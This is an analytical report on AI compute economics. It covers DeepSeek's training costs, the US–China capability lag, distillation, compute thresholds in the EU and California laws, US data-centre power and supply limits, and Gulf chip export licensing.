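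The cost comes from the same records. Two shorter stages bring the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The company said this excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the training of an R1-series DeepSeek model whose outputs helped to improve V3. DeepSeek trained on its own cluster, and at $30,000 each, a typical price for an H100, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million before any servers or buildings.

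Experiments usually cost more than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that they used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds the same pattern at MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors. So $5.6 million is a reasonable price for repeating V3's final training run once the method is known, but a newcomer would have to spend far more to develop V3.

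### Similar scores from very different amounts of compute

V3 was still trained with little compute for a model of its capability. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores and compute estimates below come from Epoch AI, which labels the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Version released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
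|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | April 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Grok 3 used about a hundred times as much training compute as DeepSeek V3 and scored two points higher, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of the compute. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to how these models rank.

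Compute better predicts which country leads. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and through 2025 the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

### The lag in 2026

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026 disagree, partly because they measure different things. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index said in April that the gap had "effectively closed", since the top American model led by only 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

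However, a gap of a few percent in score can correspond to a lag of many months. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 6% below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the leader at the time. OpenAI's o3 had passed V3.2's score in April, almost eight months earlier.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the lag in months, using a method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April, was about eight months behind. It rated V4 at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

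Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). That is a lag of six months. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

Cybersecurity tests didn't support that. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate set of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the American models did so in 20 cases on average.

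Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure the lag. New models arrive in jumps, so an analyst has to choose whether to compare a Chinese model with the next American one above it, the next one below it, or a line fitted through them all. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the fitted line. A short lag can also mean a wide gap in capability when the leading models are improving quickly. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, trailed closed ones by only four months on average, but by eight index points. Eight points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier since September 2024.

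### The lag that compute alone would predict

American developers' lead in compute is much larger than a few percent. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as China's whole AI industry. That fits the figures in the previous section if China's rented chips are left out. Without them, ChinaTalk's estimate for China is 1.8 million H100e, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.7 million.

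A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be training at roughly the scale the leaders reached 20 months ago. The compute used to train notable models doubles about every six months, and a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings.

But the follower doesn't have to use the methods of 20 months ago. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. With four times the compute and three times the efficiency each year, the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of 12 a year, and a tenfold gap puts the follower only 11 months behind. If the follower can also learn from the leaders' models, and this shrinks the effective gap from tenfold to fourfold, the lag falls to just under seven months.

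The threefold and fourfold figures are only illustrative, but the example shows that a seven-month lag is possible even if compute matters a great deal, as long as methods spread quickly and followers can borrow from leaders.

### Better methods, open papers and distillation

DeepSeek did find ways to save compute. Besides using few parameters at a time, it used short 8-bit numbers and kept chips calculating during training while data moved between them, which helped make up for the H800's slow links. Moonshot has gone further in the same direction. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion per token, from 16 of its 896 sub-networks. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

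Epoch AI doubts that a shortage of compute makes better engineers, because testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and companies with plenty of it developed the modern form of large language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Those companies also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Ideas spread between developers, though. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Chinese developers also publish a lot. According to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), Moonshot released K3's weights with a detailed technical report and three of its training tools. This saves other Chinese companies from repeating Moonshot's experiments,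 but OpenAI and Google can read the report too. Open publication shortens the lag only to the extent that followers learn more useful things from leaders than leaders learn from them.

Distillation, which now loosely means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, favours followers more clearly. A 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark where R1 scored 97%. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, at 62% to R1's 72%. A version with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but 34% in science, so narrow skills seem to transfer more easily than broad knowledge.

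Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, though it competes with them and so has an interest in making the accusation. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. A developer that relies on distillation needs the leader to keep selling access to its best model.

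### Public tests and real work

Some of the apparent catching-up happened only on the tests. When DeepSeek chose the benchmarks, V4 looked about two months behind the American leaders, and on CAISI's it was eight months behind. GLM-5.2 shows where such a difference can come from:

| Test | Available to the public | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6% | 100% |
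| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7% | 78.0% |

The mathematics test is so easy for current models that their scores barely differ. Developers can also tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on text that contains the answers. Neither is possible with PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private, so outsiders also can't check whether it is fair. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead, but it committed to its list of benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, and for both Chinese models it reproduced the developer's own science score.

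Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's American competitor Anthropic, made a similar complaint about Kimi K3. In *Import AI 465*, he wrote that its brittleness "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'" (Clark, 2026), meaning that Moonshot may have tuned it to the usual benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested distillation as a reason for K3's weak results in cybersecurity.

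The choice of test also affects the latest ranking. On 8 December 2026 the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap was only four points in January, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Artificial Analysis has since raised the weight of unpublished questions to 60% and that of complex agent tasks to 55%, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

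Private tests and long tasks are probably closer to real work than public benchmarks are. If so, the lead that comes with more compute is larger than it appeared on those benchmarks in early 2026.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Like Sastry and colleagues, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that the developers with the most compute stay ahead when methods improve. Suppose one developer can carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and another a run of 10²⁵. If a newly published method halves the compute needed for any given result, the smaller developer can build what used to take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the larger one what used to take 2 × 10²⁶, so the ratio between them is still ten. Some methods increase the ratio because they save proportionally more in larger runs. Epoch AI gives the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as an example.

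Prices in 2026 fit this argument. CAISI found that in the spring DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Huxiu reported that by December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests and scored 57, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 and scored 42. American developers had also become more efficient.

The cost of reaching a given AI capability keeps falling, regardless of who leads the field. GPT-4's training run would cost about $39 million on H100s at $2 per chip-hour, assuming, as Sastry and colleagues do, that the chips run at 30% of peak speed. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, the same result would cost about $160,000 after five years, even with no improvement in chips. DeepSeek's V3 is evidence of this trend, since it beat GPT-4 within two years using about a sixth of the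 compute.

A lead in compute therefore doesn't prevent others from gaining dangerous abilities. K3, which anyone with enough hardware can download, completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts.

### Compute spent after training

So far capability has meant what a model can do once it is trained, but it also depends on how much computation it gets when it runs. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so for one the size of V3:

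2 × 37 billion × 500 tokens ≈ 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP for a short answer

2 × 37 billion × 20,000 tokens ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a long chain of reasoning

The longer answer takes 40 times as much compute with the same weights. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best index scores have risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models that don't reason, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models also get extra training, so the faster rise can't all be due to inference.

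A user can also spend compute on repeated attempts. If K3's attempts at the simulated network are independent and one in ten succeeds, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The most capable closed model succeeded seven times in ten, so it would need only two attempts for the same chance. More inference can make up for a weaker model, but here it takes about 11 times as many attempts, and defenders of a real network might notice the failures.

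This makes total compute a better measure of power and the size of a single training run a worse one. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference. According to genaiassembling's blog post *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot, which has far less compute, had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was running short. A developer can be only months behind in the quality of its best model but much further behind in how many people or agents it can serve. It may fall further behind as models do more of the AI research, because companies with more chips can run more automated researchers.

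### Laws that use training compute as a trigger

Some legislators have used training compute to decide which AI models deserve scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Kimi K2 Thinking is below both thresholds. Kimi K3 would pass the EU threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. By the same formula, it would need 160 trillion to pass California's.

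Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for thresholds in 2024. They see training compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination but doesn't settle whether they are dangerous. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) summarises their reasons: compute correlates with capability and potential risk, and it is easier to quantify than a model's other inputs. A developer can also calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

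Sara Hooker argued against fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She held that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that no one can predict which abilities appear at which scale well enough to justify a fixed number. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms among the ways a model can become more capable without more compute, and so stay under a threshold.

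Events since then have mostly supported Hooker. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that no known model exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 passed that level the same month and Grok 4 did in July, but that GPT-5, which scored higher than either, did not. The EU's threshold covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2 Thinking, which scores almost 20 points higher on the index. False alarms are tolerable in a first filter because they lead only to unnecessary evaluations, but a capable model that the filter misses may not be evaluated.

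The thresholds still identify the companies with the largest training runs, and Heim and Koessler never claimed that compute alone would be enough. But identifying those companies gets harder as more models cross the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Raising the thresholds would keep the list short but miss more models like V3. Lowering them to 10²⁴ would include V3, along with many harmless models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

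Regulators also have to find out how much compute a developer used. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing scheme has an independent technical way to confirm reported figures, or to tell whether a developer has stayed under a threshold by distilling a larger model or splitting up its training. Outsiders could check the compute figure for V3 because DeepSeek published the model's parameters, tokens and chip-hours. OpenAI published none of these for GPT-5, so even a regulator would have to start from OpenAI's own figure.

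## American AI companies and the physical limits on spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have raised enormous sums from investors and need no export licence for chips they use in the United States, so they are a good test of whether money alone can buy compute. In 2025 and 2026, all three ordered capacity much faster than suppliers could deliver it.

### Gigawatts on order and in operation

AI companies usually give the size of an order in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, since a data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run. The figures aren't always comparable, because some cover only the servers and networking equipment (IT power) and others cover the whole site, including cooling. One planned campus in Texas would use 1.4 GW of IT power and about 2 GW for the whole site.

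OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its compute would cost about $600 billion, and by July it had raised the figure to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In April it announced that it had reached its goal of 10 GW in the United States, originally set for 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that this capacity was under contract, and OpenAI had signed 3 of the 10 GW in the previous 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The company was running on about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. In August it leased a planned campus of another 10 GW, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*.

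Anthropic had to list its commitments in the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion of fixed purchase commitments and about $50 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Six months later the figures were $266 billion and $321 billion. By November the total was $900.9 billion, but only $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and the last payments are due in 2045, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nearly a quarter of the total may never be paid, because about $214 billion is in deals that can be cancelled or that depend on a supplier first securing finance, a site or a permit, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

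Anthropic has committed to about 15 GW of compute, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post. It had about 1.4 GW in 2025, and an industry newsletter that Parekh cites projects 5 GW for 2026 and more than 15 GW for 2028.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, owned most of its chips, unlike the other two. It planned to add 660,000 chips in 2026 to reach a total of about 1.44 million, according to Morales (2026) in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. To run them all, it is building a 1.2 GW power plant. Owning the chips has therefore not freed it from waiting for electricity.

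Stargate, the $500 billion programme that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025, is the clearest example of the gap between announced and operating capacity. Excluding a site in the United Arab Emirates, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites in April 2026, with more than 9 GW planned. Only the site in Abilene, Texas, was running. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch AI first put Abilene's capacity at 0.6 GW because four buildings looked complete, then halved the figure to 0.3 GW when a post by Oracle implied that only two were in use. About 3% of the planned capacity was therefore running 15 months after the announcement.

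The dates and costs below are estimates from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Builders began clearing the land at the end of May 2024.

| Buildings running | Date | Months since clearing | IT power | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | 16 | 103 MW | 127,000 H100e | $3.9 billion |
| 2 | December 2025 | 19 | 206 MW | 255,000 H100e | $7.8 billion |
| 4 | May 2026 | 24 | 412 MW | 509,000 H100e | $15.6 billion |
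| 6 | September 2026 | 27 | 618 MW | 764,000 H100e | $23.4 billion |
| 8 | November 2026 | 29 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | $31.2 billion |

Oracle has confirmed the first six buildings. Epoch AI inferred the date for the last two from how long an earlier building took.

In *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Cleanview, a research firm that tracks data centres, reports that thousands of people worked around the clock on the first two buildings in Abilene. It was the fastest construction the firm had measured. The next two buildings, due in March 2026, were at least two months late. Amazon began building for Anthropic in Indiana at about the same time as work began in Abilene, and its site passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth of that capacity.

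### What $10 billion buys

Suppose a buyer has $10 billion for Nvidia's B300, a chip of the current Blackwell generation, and pays about $40,000 for each. This is an assumed price, since large buyers negotiate their own. On paper the order comes to

$10 billion ÷ $40,000 = 250,000 chips

250,000 × 2.5 = 625,000 H100e

The factor of 2.5 follows Epoch AI's definition of an H100-equivalent, which is based on 8-bit speed. The speeds used are "dense" speeds, which leave out the gain some chips get by skipping zeros.

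The chips also need servers, networks, buildings and power. At Abilene's ratio of about 2.06 kilowatts of IT power per chip, 250,000 chips need about 515 megawatts. At Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the whole project would cost $19.6 billion, almost twice the price of the chips. According to Cleanview, an empty building with a power supply costs $9 to 11 billion per gigawatt, or about $5 billion for this project. Most of the remaining $4 to 5 billion in non-chip costs would go on servers and networking.

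If the $10 billion has to pay for everything, it buys far less:

$10 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW ≈ 263 MW

263 MW ÷ 2.06 kW ≈ 128,000 chips ≈ 320,000 H100e

Even this may be optimistic. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traced the loans behind part of Anthropic's expansion, which included $34.5 billion for slightly over 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of buildings. Together, the systems and buildings cost about $45 billion per gigawatt. Parekh uses at least $50 billion per gigawatt. At $50 billion, the buyer would get about 97,000 chips, or 240,000 H100e.

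If the buyer started from an empty field and built as fast as at Abilene, the first building would be running after 16 months, and the full 320,000 H100e would arrive after 19 to 24 months. A buyer who already had a site and a power connection could finish sooner, but would still have to do more than order chips. Anthropic says it has to arrange compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it.

Renting chips that are already running is the quickest way to get compute. Anthropic made its first deal with SpaceX in May 2026 and confirmed to Techopedia that it would pay about $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, $10 billion would cover eight months of rent, and the renter would not own any of the chips.

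### Packaging and memory

Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips and can use whichever arrive first. But all four designers depend on the same few suppliers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and for packaging, the step in which TSMC joins the memory to the processor, so a buyer who switches designers still has to wait for both.

Even a favoured customer like Anthropic has to wait for chips. In April 2026 it announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027. The amount was 3.5 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*.

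In the short run, paying more mainly affects whose chips TSMC packages first. The compute the whole industry sells has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly 26% a quarter, yet Broadcom's shipments of TPU compute doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Part of that increase came from a faster TPU model, but the number of chips also rose by about 65%, according to Epoch AI. TSMC is unlikely to have expanded its packaging lines by that much in three months. It is more likely that Broadcom had reserved the capacity long before, or that deliveries happened to bunch together. Large orders placed years ahead can increase supply, because they give TSMC a reason to build new lines.

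The supply of HBM responds to price a little sooner. Memory makers use the same kind of silicon wafers for HBM and ordinary computer memory, so they can shift some production to HBM for AI buyers, who pay more. Phone and computer makers then get less memory and pay more for it. Making more HBM without making less of other memory requires new factories, which take years to build. Chinese chipmakers have a worse HBM shortage because export controls cut them off from most foreign supply.

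### Power

An AI company can afford almost any price for electricity, but paying more does little to shorten the wait for a grid connection. Parekh cites an energy analyst's estimate that a leading developer such as Anthropic could pay $12,791 per megawatt-hour, about 250 times a typical wholesale price of $50, and still earn a return. Between 2022 and 2024, the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and the largest utility in Ohio stopped taking requests. Two firms that Parekh cites suggest that data centres could get power sooner by agreeing to switch off for a few peak hours a year.

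Developers have tried to avoid the wait by building their own power plants. The most efficient gas plants use combined-cycle turbines, which capture waste heat to generate more electricity, but their lead times have grown to as long as seven years. The three main manufacturers overbuilt during a gas boom in the early 2000s and, according to Cleanview, have chosen to raise prices rather than expand production much.

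Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, ordered 29 smaller turbines derived from jet engines instead. Another of OpenAI's partners ordered more than 670 piston engines for a second Texas site, and a third chose fuel cells. These companies did increase supply by spending money on equipment designed for other uses, but lead times for jet-engine turbines soon grew too.

A company can also buy another company's place in the queue for equipment. Anthropic is paying the equipment supplier OnePWR $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators, according to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). Under the deal, which includes engineering and construction services, Anthropic takes over orders that OnePWR had already placed with the manufacturer Caterpillar. The deal adds no generators to the world's supply, and Anthropic still expects to wait up to two years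 for delivery. Anthropic also warned investors that electrical equipment, including the transformers that convert voltage between the grid and the data centre, can take years to obtain because manufacturers have limited capacity.

Private power is expensive, but it can be worth the price if it saves time. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, put the cost of the company's buildings at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, about twice the usual price. Parekh reports estimates that each month of earlier operation at a 330 MW campus in Louisiana would bring Anthropic about $1.3 billion in revenue for $200 million in chip rent. An extra $9 billion per gigawatt would add about $3 billion to the cost of that campus, so it would pay for itself if the campus opened three months sooner. The revenue figure assumes that every chip serves customers rather than training models.

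The time saved is far from certain, however. Problems with power and cooling took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter, and the first site to reach 1 GW, in Indiana, used the grid. Money also can't remove some obstacles. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline meant to supply gas to a 2.45 GW Stargate site.

### Who gets served first

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on other companies for most of their compute because those companies already have chips, buildings and power, or can borrow to get them. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its suppliers pay for the data centres and recover the cost from the rent Anthropic pays them.

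For example, in the $34.5 billion loan for TPUs, a company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which sells the systems, has agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accept 5.75% interest on the largest part of the protected debt but want 8.5% on an unprotected part that ranks behind it for repayment. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

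Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute. That seems right for Anthropic, as long as suppliers such as Broadcom and Google are willing to back it financially. A customer with the same plans but without that backing might have to pay more interest or be unable to find lenders at all.

Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI may also find it harder to borrow. Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. His company SpaceX competes with these companies, so he has an interest in making this claim. But Anthropic has also warned investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside finance, and that they may deliver late, charge more or deliver nothing if they can't get it.

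The large cloud companies have the money, but they also need the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that they may "prioritize their own compute needs", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But all three also have reasons to serve Anthropic, since they have invested in it and use its models. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, and Amazon agreed to invest more in Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Neither side treated price as the only thing that decides who gets compute. Anthropic offers its suppliers large orders, long contracts and, in some cases, payment even for capacity it doesn't use.

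Buyers who need compute at short notice pay more for it. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took delivery of $5 billion of short-term compute, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. It spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the previous one. By October its agreements with SpaceX alone were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. But either side can end them with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027, so SpaceX could take its chips back well before Anthropic's own data centres are ready.

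The SpaceX deal doesn't show the going rate for renting a chip. Augment describes the $1.25 billion a month as rent for Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips. That would be nearly $8 an hour per chip, compared with the $2 to $3 consistent with CoreWeave's accounts in 2025. But Anthropic also uses Colossus 2, so the fee probably covers many more chips than those at Colossus 1.

To avoid depending on its rivals, Anthropic has started leasing chips directly and placing them in buildings that other companies run for it. It commits to the buildings before choosing the chips, because the buildings take longer and cost less.

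### Whether the shortages will last

High prices normally attract investment, and new supply then ends the shortage. Much of this is already happening. Former bitcoin miners such as TeraWulf and Riot Platforms are turning their power connections over to AI, and the equipment maker Vertiv says its prefabricated power and cooling units halve installation time. The amount of compute sold is also growing 2.5-fold a year, which is very fast for any heavy industry.

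But the leading developers have been growing faster still. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI added up to 6.1 million H100e, about 31% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise by a factor of 1.6 a year:

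31% → 49% → 78% → 125%

If American AI companies kept growing at their current rate, by the end of 2028 they would need more chips than exist. Their growth therefore has to slow before then, unless chip production speeds up. Speeding up production would be difficult because companies already spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI judges that a faster expansion would require dramatic economic changes.

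Supply does respond to investment, but the shortage will last until supply catches up with demand. When OpenAI gave up an expansion at Abilene in March 2026, Microsoft took the capacity. New suppliers can relieve one bottleneck, such as turbines, but developers may then have to wait for chips or transformers.

Weaker demand could end the shortage sooner than new factories do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring. Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it orders too little, and could be unable to pay if it orders too much. Amodei therefore plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what the company expects, so some of its shortage comes from caution. Anthropic has since admitted that it underestimated its needs, and its commitments have grown enormously. Slower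 demand would make compute easier to get, but Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic would still owe rent on capacity it may not need, while its customers are free to leave.

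## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as licensed buyers

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have large state investment funds, plenty of energy and friendly relations with Washington. Unlike American companies, they need the US government's permission to buy advanced AI chips. Each buys mainly through a state-backed company, the UAE through G42 in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia through Humain.

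### From licence delays to approval

Nvidia disclosed in August 2023 that it needed licences to sell its best chips to some customers in the Middle East. That November, BIS extended the requirement to all of the UAE and Saudi Arabia because it had placed both in Country Group D:4, a list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and it was slow to grant licences.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added a limit on numbers. For most countries, including these two, it capped imports through 2027 at a total processing performance of 790 million:

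790 million ÷ 15,800 per H100 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Data centre operators that met security obligations could apply to import chips outside the cap. The cap would have been tight for everyone else, since 50,000 H100s have about the same compute as 20,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which need only about 40 MW. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule on 13 May.

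Two days later, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such project outside the United States, with a first phase of 1 GW. OpenAI said the first phase would host Stargate UAE, its first Stargate site abroad. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

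The agreement didn't remove the need for licences, and six months passed before the Commerce Department granted any to the two national companies. On 19 November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's analysis *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Still, at 2.5 H100e per chip, G42's licence alone covered about 88,000 H100e, well above the abandoned January cap for the whole country.

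### What the 2026 rule allows

In July 2026 the United States eased its export controls on the UAE, but not on Saudi Arabia. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moves the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, which includes many close American allies. For most goods, this gives sellers more ways to ship without applying for a licence. For AI chips, BIS kept the licence requirement and exempted only a list of approved recipients. This is much narrower than the change described in some press reports, which said advanced chips were licence-free for the whole country, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*.

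| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment of AI chips since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| State-owned companies and government contractors | Licence needed unless listed by name |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
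| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else | Licence needed |

The exemption applies only if the organisation receiving the chips and all the end users are on the list. Other companies can ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Sellers still need a licence if the chips are meant for a prohibited use or user.

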